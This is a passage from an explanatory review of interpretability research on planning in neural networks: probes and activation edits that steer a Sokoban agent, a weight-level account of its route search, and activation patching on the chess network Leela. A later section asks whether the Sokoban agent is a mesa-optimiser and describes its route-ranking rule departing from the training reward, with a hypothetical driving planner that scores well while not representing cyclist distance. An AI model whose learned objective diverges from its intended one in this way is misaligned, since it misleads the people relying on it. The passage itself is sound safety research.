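To test whether the agent's plans improve with time, Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and scored the decoded plan after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts, in all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's summary of the study, argues that an agent that only looked up memorised responses would not necessarily show this. The summary also notes that the decoded routes are still coherent in levels with six boxes, two more than in training.

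The labels used to score the decoded plan come from what the agent does after it has finished thinking, so any network whose activations settle over time would match them better at the end than at the beginning. The rising score therefore shows that the decoded plan converges on the agent's later behaviour, but not that the plan gets better. The evidence that it gets better is that the agent also solves more puzzles after thinking.

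A graded version of the corridor puzzle, in which the obvious first push seals off a second box, has 80 levels at each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps at length 2, two at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grows backward from the far box towards the entrance. When it reaches the entrance, the arrows there change, and the agent pushes the first box out of the way.

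The imaginary heuristic agent that only marks squares would also need more time for longer corridors. But it would not have a connected path of future moves, which the probes detect in the Sokoban agent.

### Adding a plan to the network

All of this could still be a forecast that the rest of the network ignores. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues took the weights that a probe had learned for a class and added them to the activations at one square:

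$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 activations at the square in column $x$ and row $y$. The effect on the probe follows directly. The new score for class $k$ is

$$w_k \cdot (g_{x,y} + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2,$$

so it always goes up. That part is just arithmetic, and the agent's next moves are the actual result.

The researchers built two sets of levels in which the agent can take a short route or a long one and, left alone, takes the short one. In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. At every step, the researchers add the NEVER vector for Agent Approach Direction to every square on the short path. They also add a direction vector, DOWN in one of their examples, to the first square of the long path until the agent steps onto it. Neither the board nor the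 agent's input is changed. After four steps in the DOWN example, the decoded arrows run along the long path.

In a Box-Shortcut level, three boxes are right next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. This time the vectors come from the Box Push Direction probe. The researchers add the NEVER vector along the short route. At the box's starting square, they add the vector for the direction that begins the long route (RIGHT in one example) until the agent has pushed the box off that square.

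An intervention counts as a success only if the agent solves the whole level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. These are the success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Intervention | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
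| Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | 94.6 (0.5) | 90.1 (1.9) | 98.8 (0.0) |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7 (32.7) | 29.8 (36.8) | 27.8 (37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probe | 56.2 (1.4) | 72.7 (1.1) | 80.6 (2.4) |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5 (13.9) | 30.9 (25.8) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The control is essential because random vectors succeed nearly a third of the time in most of these tests, and the very large standard deviations mean that some work far better than others. They probably succeed because adding almost anything large to the squares of the short route disturbs those squares enough to make the agent avoid the route. Without the control, a reader might credit the plan with the whole 56.2% success rate for box routes in layer 1, where random vectors achieve 31.5%. In layer 3 the rates are 80.6% and 4.1%, so this kind of disturbance can explain little of the result.

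The 200 levels in each set also come from only 25 designs, each of which the researchers rotated and reflected to make eight versions.

Bush and colleagues then left out the NEVER vectors and added only the direction vectors. Success fell in both sets, much more sharply for walking paths than for box routes, so the high Agent-Shortcut figures depend heavily on marking where the agent should *not* walk. Multiplying the vectors by a small number had little effect, and multiplying them by a large one lowered success again, probably because the activations no longer resembled those the later computation was trained on.

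In a third experiment, they tried to improve the agent's play on the corridor puzzles, which it always fails when it has to move immediately. In some runs, they added the vector for the agent walking in at the corridor entrance, which roughly reproduces the state the network reaches by itself given enough computation before moving. In others, they added the vector for pushing the first box out of the way. Either edit, in suitable layers, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise couldn't. This result is harder to explain as disruption, because scrambling a few squares may well spoil a plan but is unlikely to supply the missing part of a correct one.

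The results also varied by layer. In layer 2, the walking vector worked very well, while the box vector did no better than random. In layer 3, the box vector was much more effective than the walking vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, but this is a guess based on success rates. A probe's vector may also include channels that are active alongside the plan but don't affect it, and only examining the weights can show which ones those are.

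Taufeeque and colleagues applied probes of the same design to a DRC(3,3) they had trained separately. They also found that the decoded plan influences play and improves with more computation, so the finding doesn't depend on a single trained network.

These interventions changed the agent's route but not its destination. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent finished the puzzle, with all four boxes on targets. The experiments therefore satisfy the third of Bush and colleagues' conditions, that plans influence action, but they don't locate anything in the network that represents the plans' purpose. An engineer who repeated them on a driving planner, as Jeon and colleagues did in part with small driving policies, could learn how to make the car change lanes without learning why the planner selects one lane over the other.

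### When the plans appear during training

If the agent benefits from thinking time because it uses that time to improve its plans, the benefit and the ability to improve plans should appear together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps of play, for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, since the labels depend on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve only when given five thinking steps.

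The two measures correlated strongly. Copies of the agent with poorly formed plan representations gained little from thinking, and they gained reliably only once the probes scored well.

This is weak evidence on its own. Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so almost any two measures of skill would correlate. The labels are also a problem, because an untrained agent moves erratically and no probe could predict its moves well. Bush and colleagues also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and the fifteenth tick, and found that the copies whose plans improved were the ones that solved more levels with thinking time. A general rise in skill could still produce that pattern, but it is less likely to be a coincidence than the first correlation.

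### Other networks

The DRC design suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the same shape as the board and it runs several ticks per move. Bush and colleagues trained three other networks to check how far the findings depend on this design.

One agent had a single layer and nine ticks. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained only 0.8% on the medium set from five thinking steps, so a behavioural test would barely have detected planning. Probes still detected both concepts, and the Agent-Shortcut interventions were very successful.

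Another agent had nine layers and one tick, making it close to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% from thinking. Only layers 6 to 8 held a clear plan for box pushes, and only layers 8 and 9 held one for the agent's own movement. The box probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but the box interventions worked much better at layer 6, so choosing a layer to edit by probe accuracy would have led to the wrong one. Bush and colleagues think that several layers carry the box plan and only one of them changes it.

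The third network matters most for driving because, like many driving planners, it has no recurrent memory. It is a residual network of 24 blocks that computes each move in a single pass. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movement up to about the sixteenth, after which both declined. This is consistent with the network working out the box routes before the agent's movement. The decoded box routes formed a successful plan by the tenth block in only two of the four examples that Bush and colleagues show.

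Interventions also worked on this network after the researchers multiplied the probe vectors by four. They were very successful at the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there than at later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block forms a rough plan, which later blocks refine. The interventions may also have succeeded there simply because an early change has more of the network left in which to take effect. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues call the evidence for this network preliminary.

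### A game with moving opponents

Unlike Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, Mini PacMan has ghosts that chase the agent as it walks through a maze eating food. For 20 turns after it eats a power pill, the agent can eat the ghosts. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on randomly generated 13 × 13 mazes and tried the same probes.

The researchers found little sign of the original Agent Approach Direction label in the activations. This isn't surprising, because the label covers the whole rest of the episode, and no agent could know where the ghosts will have driven it in 200 steps' time. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. A 1 × 1 probe was enough to predict the squares, but predicting the direction as well took a 3 × 3 probe, so they couldn't tell whether the network spreads the directions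 over neighbouring positions or represents only the squares.

The decoded paths looked different from those in Sokoban. They often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, they had no fixed length, and large parts of them changed from step to step. Bush and colleagues conclude that the 16-step label only roughly matches whatever this agent uses to plan.

Traffic resembles Mini PacMan more than Sokoban, since other road users move and a drive has no final position to solve for. An investigator who probes a driving planner for the wrong stretch of future could easily conclude that it has no plan. Someone who tries enough labels will eventually find one that a probe can predict, and could wrongly conclude that the planner does have a plan. An intervention would help tell these mistakes apart, but Bush and colleagues report none for Mini PacMan, so the paths they decoded may be forecasts that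 the agent never uses.

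## Tracing the plan and its ranking of paths to the weights

Probe vectors can steer the DRC agent, but they don't show which of its channels matter or how the network computes their values. Finding that out requires reading the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for a large part of a Sokoban network in *Interpreting learned search*, which they later revised and published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They used FAR.AI's DRC(3,3), the agent that paces before its first push. It had trained for 2 billion steps on 10 × 10 boards, which it receives as colour images with one pixel per square.

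### Path channels

The study concentrates on the network's hidden state, the grid of numbers that each layer passes to the next layer and to its own next tick. Each layer computes its hidden state $h$ from its cell state $c$, the memory that Bush and colleagues probed:

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c).$$

Here $o$ is a gate, another grid that the layer computes from its current inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The hidden state has 32 channels per layer, or 96 in all. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the hidden state with its average value at the start of every step, the agent solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by only 21%, so the network carries most information from one step to the next through the hidden state.

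They then inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them into groups:

| Group | What a channel in the group records | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of those directions together | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
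| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, at every square | 4 |
| Entity | Where the targets are, and sometimes the boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The path channels are the 59 channels in the first three groups. In a "box down" channel, strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will go down. A route is a chain of such squares, each one pointing to the next. (Some channels use negative numbers for this, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which the researchers corrected for.)

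Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square, one going right now and the other going down later. The network keeps these moves apart with separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels predict the next ten or so moves very well, and the long-term ones predict moves up to 50 steps away. Here, the long-term "down" channel is active at the shared square well in advance, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the "right" channel becomes inactive and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel. This gives the map of arrows a partial order in time, at least at squares that the plan uses twice.

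### How a route starts and grows

The network computes each channel with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. A 3 × 3 kernel computes a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. If only the weight for the left-hand neighbour is large, the kernel copies each value one square to the right.

Routes start in the encoder, the part of the network that first processes the image. For the "box right" channels, the encoder's kernels generally activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. A box moving right would enter the first kind of square and would reach the target from the second, so the network begins a route from both ends at once.

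Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights that lengthen these fragments "plan extension kernels." When the "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it at the square to the left. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route going right can continue down. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes mostly turn where they can't continue straight.

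The kernels alone would extend a route through the target and into the wall behind it. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at targets and obstacles, which cancel the activation that spills over.

Bush and colleagues had inferred that the network searches from both ends by watching decoded arrows appear. The kernels are much better evidence, because they show why the arrows grow that way, and the same weights apply to every level. They also encode one of Sokoban's rules, which square a push leads to. In the first version of their study, Taufeeque and colleagues called this a transition model, the part of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they describe it as part of one. The later description is more accurate, because a box can turn a corner only if the agent can walk round to its other side,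 and the extension kernels as described only connect neighbouring squares.

The clear forward and backward shapes come from averaging many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that extend "box down" routes did not match the ideal pattern.

The agent-movement channels turn a box's route into moves by copying it, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Their own extension kernels also find the agent's path to the box. The local next-action channels then pick out the arrow at the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread that choice over the whole board for the final layers to use. After each move, the new image cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

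### Choosing between two equally good routes

In one of the study's test levels, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. On the network's second tick, the encoder has already started both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations at the box's square. Over the next six ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes and add the turns.

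The box can't leave in two directions, and the weights between the short-term box channels settle which one it takes. Each direction has a positive connection to itself and negative connections to the other directions, an arrangement called winner-takes-all. In the trained network, the average strengths are about 0.5 and 0.2. Leaving out the gates and every other input, one update at the box's square looks roughly like this:

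$$\text{down}' = 0.5\,\text{down} - 0.2\,\text{right}, \qquad \text{right}' = 0.5\,\text{right} - 0.2\,\text{down}.$$

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that each update multiplies the sum of the two directions by 0.3 and their difference by 0.7. The difference as a share of the sum therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3 with each update. If "down" starts at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, "right" is negative after five updates. A perfect tie would last forever in this simplified version, but in the real network the connection from "down" to itself is slightly stronger than the one from "right" to itself. "Down" is the stronger direction at the box's square by the sixth tick, the last tick of the agent's second step.

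When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that in this level the network holds two alternatives at the same time, and that these weights let it eliminate one based on the alternatives' relative strength. Bush and colleagues' pictures of changing plans couldn't show this.

The long-term channels are exempt from this competition, which makes sense, since a move planned for later shouldn't lose to one planned for now.

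### Abandoning a dead end

The same extension kernels can undo a route. The study shows this on a 20 × 20 level where the backward chain from the target reaches a junction and can either continue up the board or turn to the side. The weights for going straight are larger, so the chain continues up, hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall.

At that second wall, the "box right" channel becomes strongly negative. The same kernels that spread positive activation along a route spread this negative activation back along the chain. This weakens the route all the way to the junction, where the alternative direction takes over. The new chain then meets the one growing from the box, and the network has a complete route by its tenth step.

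To check the explanation, the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The network then kept the dead-end route and planned straight through the wall. This is better evidence of evaluation than a picture of one plan replacing another, because the researchers know which signal eliminated the bad route, where that signal came from, and that the network keeps the route without it.

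This signal provides a fairly narrow evaluation, though. It marks a route as blocked, whereas a chess program's evaluation can compare two positions that are both legal and reachable.

### Testing the channels

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium-difficulty levels. They replaced the activations of a group of channels with the values the network would have produced from the previous board with a blank memory. The channels could still do short computations, but they lost anything the network had built up earlier.

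Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from the other 37. The 10.5% drop is still sizable, and it means that some of what helps the agent solve puzzles lies outside the plan as the study defines it.

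The next test was more direct. Over 10,000 moves, the researchers edited activations according to the channels' labels to make the agent do something other than what it was about to do. They then did the same with the probes from FAR.AI's 2024 study:

| What the researchers used for the edit | Moves successfully changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9 |
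| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7 |

The near-perfect scores at the top are unsurprising, since those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was pushing one.

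Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes find a representation that predicts what the agent will do but does not cause it. This is convincing for agent movement, where the channels work more than twice as often as the probe. The conclusion is too strong for box movement, because the gap is 3.8 points and the margins of error are over 2 points on each side. The probe's vector also changes the move 82.5% of the time, so it clearly has a causal effect.

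It also has to be consistent with Bush and colleagues' success in steering their agent with probe vectors. Their test was easier to pass because they intervened at every step and blocked the short route, whereas the FAR.AI test counted single moves. When they left the short route open, they were much less successful at steering the agent's walking route, which is consistent with an agent-movement probe that only weakly specifies a particular move.

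The weights suggest why. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, so a probe trained to predict the agent's movement can score well by using box channels, entity channels or anything else that correlates with the right answer. Its vector will therefore include some channels that drive the agent and some that don't. On this evidence, an investigator who has only a probe can still use it to steer the agent, but shouldn't assume that the channels it relies on are the ones that drive the agent.

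### A bigger board and other networks

An explanation in terms of weights should also make it possible to repair the network. Its plans fade with distance and can't extend much beyond 10 to 15 squares, so the original network never completes a route on a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level. If the extension kernels are responsible, strengthening them should make the plans reach further.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that carry the hidden state between ticks and layers by a constant slightly above 1. The plan then spread further without fading, and the agent solved the level. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix reports that 1.2 solves the level and 1.4 leaves the agent stuck. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved a 16 × 16 zigzag level that the original network could not, and similar levels up to 25 × 25. The network's final layers work only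 on 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers used a small probe to choose the moves on larger ones. The probe matches the original layers only 77.9% of the time, which if anything makes the success more impressive.

To test whether the mechanism was specific to one training run, the team examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random weights. They labelled the channels with an automatic method, which is less reliable than inspection by eye. On the network they had already labelled by hand, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. In each new network, it found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, with both short-term and long-term versions. All four networks had forward and backward extension kernels. The winner-takes-all pattern was less uniform. The appendix first reports it for all four networks, but later for only most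 of them.

In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The timing is broadly similar to what Bush and colleagues saw in their own network, where planning developed within the first 50 million steps of training.

All five networks share one design, whose board-shaped memory suits this explanation very well. The researchers caution that a transformer or residual network might learn a different algorithm. Most large driving planners are not built on a grid with one cell for each place the car could be, so an investigator can't expect to find kernels like these in them.

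### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one channels have no label. The researchers call them heuristics and describe them in one table as not very useful, but write in the main text that their activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels.

The unlabelled channels may also contain more of the plan than their name suggests. To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. When the predictions used only the current board, the correlation for unlabelled channels dropped to 0.16. So these channels do vary with the agent's later moves, and path channels are not very clearly separated from the rest.

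The order in which the agent moves the boxes is a bigger gap in the explanation. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, then pushes another before returning to the first, which saves walking. The study can't explain how or when the network switches between boxes. A trivial change, such as moving the agent's starting position by one square, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan that isn't better. The network also handles each box separately and has no single representation of how the whole board would look after a series of pushes.

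Much of the difficulty in Sokoban is choosing the order in which to push the boxes. In Bush and colleagues' corridor puzzles, for instance, finding a route for either box alone is easy. Analysis of the weights has so far explained very well how the network finds a route for one box to a target, but it has explained much less about how the network avoids moves that would stop the other three boxes from reaching theirs.

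### What training rewarded and what the network ranks

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward is still to come. FAR.AI's 2024 study found no representation of a plan's value, but the later study argues that the activations representing a route also serve as a value function, because their strength determines whether the route survives.

If the ranking of paths can be traced to the weights, we can compare it with what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route to the same target is worth less. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations along a route don't encode its length. The network picks whichever route connects to the target first.

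The two rules nearly always agree because the kernels extend a route gradually from both ends, so a short route usually connects sooner than a long one. The agent therefore tends to choose short routes, as an observer would reasonably conclude from watching it play thousands of levels, but nothing in the network compares their lengths.

To tell the rules apart, the researchers needed a case where the longer route connected first. In their demonstration, the agent takes a route of 13 squares when one of only 7 is available. This is the choice expected from the rule they found in the weights, although it is a mistake by the training reward. Such cases could arise without tampering, because straight extension is stronger than turning in the kernels, so a long route with few turns might connect before a short one with many.

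The mistake lowers the score only slightly, since six extra squares lose about 0.6 points, plus the penalty for any extra walking, while finishing the puzzle earns 10. Adding a mechanism to measure length would have improved the training reward little, because the existing mechanism was right most of the time. The researchers describe the difference from the training reward as benign, which is fair in a puzzle where the box arrives either way.

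Pacing wastes steps too, but it can raise the total reward by making a solution more likely. The detour of 13 squares buys nothing.

The network has an output trained to predict future reward, including the step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels, in which case it would reflect the length of the plan. But that output guides training and doesn't choose the agent's moves. An investigator who found it first could easily mistake it for evidence that the network considers length when selecting a route.

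The claim that length plays no part is more secure for the channels the researchers analysed than for the whole network. Their informal notes on individual channels mention one that seems to store alternative paths, and removing it made solutions slightly longer on some levels. That could be ordinary damage from removing a channel, or something outside the winner-takes-all mechanism may help to keep solutions short.

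A driving planner could develop the same kind of gap. Suppose its reward included a small penalty for passing close to cyclists, and the paths its network formed most readily in training also gave cyclists more room. The planner would score well without ever representing the distance to the cyclist, and then pass too close on a street where the path it formed most readily left less room. In Sokoban, finding the gap required a description of the mechanism specific enough to predict where the agent would go wrong.

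### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found a mesa-optimiser. They cite the planning process and the path activations, which they identify as its learned value function.

The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimiser depends a good deal on the definition. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser as an AI that optimises a goal and was itself produced by an optimiser. The agent meets that definition fairly easily. They also say they identified "sort of a value function", which is more cautious than the paper's wording.

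Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition requires both search and an explicit internal objective. The case for search is now reasonably good. The network develops alternative routes side by side, drops the blocked ones and uses relative strength to choose among the rest. At least for a single box, the two-route level is direct evidence against FAR.AI's tentative earlier conclusion that the agent doesn't choose among several plans. Nobody has shown the network comparing complete solutions for all four boxes, so someone who defines search that way could still object.

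The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The goal is spread over the encoder kernels that start routes at targets, the negative values that stop routes there, and the competition that picks a winner. No single place in the network contains the goal for the network to check each plan against. An investigator can summarise these mechanisms as "connect each box to a target by whichever open route joins up first", but the network may contain nothing that corresponds to that summary as a whole.

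*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a network that solves mazes by repeatedly filling in dead ends until only the path between two points is left. The write-up calls the network technically a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. The Sokoban agent solves a considerably harder problem, but it too may only be able to connect one kind of object to another. There would be much stronger evidence that the agent has a goal separate from its methods for reaching it if editing the kernels made it reliably deliver boxes to some other feature of the board, planning around obstacles to do so.

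## Finding look-ahead in the chess network Leela

The Sokoban agent's plans are stored in channels laid out like the board, which made them relatively easy to find. Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and nobody has found channels in it that simply represent "the rook goes right from here". It also makes a single pass per move, so researchers can't test whether extra computation before a move improves its play. Many driving planners are more like Leela than the Sokoban agent in both respects.

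Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead in Leela. They set a fairly modest standard, which was that Leela should represent particular moves it will make later and that those representations should affect its current move.

### One token per square

Leela treats each of the 64 squares on a chessboard as a token, the way a language model treats a short piece of text. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it computes 768 activations for every square at every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information from one square to another.

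In its last step, Leela gives every possible move a score and turns the scores into probabilities. It computes each score using only the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, which greatly narrowed their search.

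The network plays well without the engine's external search. A slightly smaller version is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The version they studied learned to copy the results of searches that an earlier Leela network had run. Its training therefore resembles behaviour cloning, with a search program in place of the human driver. Any look-ahead inside it arose from imitation, which matters for driving planners that learn mostly from recordings. (Copying a program that searches on every move may encourage look-ahead more than copying people who drive largely by habit.)

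### Which puzzles they kept

Chess players usually count two turns, one by each side, as one move. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn separately, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which has one winning first move and a known best line of play. To filter them they used a second chess network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters and plays much worse. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

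- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so there was one obvious answer and one follow-up to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Most of the others were too easy. A heuristic could find the move in an easy puzzle, so there is less reason to expect look-ahead.

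The researchers kept only the puzzles Leela solved, because for those they know which future to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing a wrong line, but there are many of these and the researchers have no way to tell which one to test.

The results therefore apply to hard positions with one good line, where Leela chose correctly. They don't show how much Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. They also exclude its mistakes, but a crash investigator would want to know what a driving planner represented when it chose badly.

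The filter also made one kind of puzzle more common. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square Leela has just moved to, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there. The effects that Jenner and colleagues report are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

The team says it chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles and didn't tune them on its results. But in a post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner writes that the team first tried ordinary tactics puzzles and got noisy results, often with small effects. Discarding the puzzles that the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". That is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it means the average effects come from a set of puzzles where the team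 already had reason to expect large effects.

### Activation patching on one puzzle

In the study's running example, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Without the rook move, White would lose the knight for nothing. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

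Activation patching tests this as follows:

1. Run Leela on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board where the knight move no longer works, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with those saved from the altered board. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

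A large fall means that the replaced activations held information that Leela's output depended on, and that this information differed between the two boards. Repeating the procedure for every square and layer maps where the important information is.

The map depends on the altered board. The most useful alterations are small ones that make the winning line fail for a reason that isn't obvious. When the team used an unrelated position, many parts of the network appeared important because almost everything differed. A crude change, such as putting an enemy pawn where it attacks g6, would also be a poor choice, since a simple heuristic could detect it.

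Finding such an alteration by hand for 22,500 puzzles would take too long, so Jenner and colleagues used the weak network again. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. It kept a board only if Leela's probability for the original winning move dropped below 10% while the weak network's preference for that move barely fell. It also threw out boards that made Leela's position much better, since those usually created an even stronger move elsewhere. From the rest, it picked the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

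The patching therefore concentrates on whatever lets Leela detect a difference that the weak network misses. That could be look-ahead, but it could also be better pattern recognition, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network.

In the example, the altered board differs from the original at h6, on the file the rook needs for its checkmate. In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect because the inputs differ there. In a late layer, the largest effect is at g6, where the network computes the score for the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although the knight doesn't go there and the boards are identical at that square.

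### How large the effect is

The same pattern holds on average across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in log odds. A move with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A fall of $\Delta$ in log odds multiplies the odds by $e^{-\Delta}$.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Suppose the move started at 50%, so its odds were 1. The new odds are $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$, and the new probability is

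$$\frac{0.153}{1 + 0.153} \approx 0.13.$$

For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. These maximums averaged 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it measures the third move's square against the highest of 61 values in every puzzle.

The same fall in log odds looks less dramatic when Leela starts out more confident:

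| Probability before patching (%) | After a fall of 0.55 (%) | After a fall of 1.88 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 13 |
| 70 | 57 | 26 |
| 90 | 84 | 58 |

The effects vary a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they appear, but that some puzzles show almost none even after all the filtering. The team looked at several of these puzzles and thought it could explain them, though Jenner conceded that this needn't convince anyone else.

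Another surprise is that the square of the opponent's reply is not comparably important, even though Leela's follow-up depends on that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make Leela's first move look any worse.

### One entry in one attention head

If information about the third move is stored on its landing square, the transformer's attention heads must carry it to the landing square of the first move, where Leela computes the score. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information the receiving square takes from the sending square. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights.

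Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, those squares are h4 and g6.

To test whether this connection matters, they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so it is surprising that removing one can change the move.

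The explanation is only partial. In most puzzles, removing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so the information must often travel by other routes, or Leela must find the move some other way. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from Leela's first move, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing this one.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Their attention follows the way a particular piece moves, so a "knight head" connects squares a knight's jump apart. Jenner and colleagues looked at example positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. If a puzzle's third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. They left open the connection back to the square the rook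 came from, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces or information from a random square had little effect. The network seems to use both where the rook will land and what it can do from there. Using the rook's later options is closer to predicting consequences, the hardest of Bush and colleagues' three conditions to check, than storing only its landing square would be.

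### Predicting the third move with a probe

None of these interventions reads off what the third move is. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that works much as an attention head does when it computes its weights. The probe takes the square $t_1$ where the first move lands, which anyone can get from Leela's output, and gives every square $y$ a score for being where the third move lands:

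$$s_y = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1}).$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations at square $y$. The probe learns two tables of weights, $U$ and $V$, each of which reduces 768 numbers to 32. The probe picks the square with the highest score.

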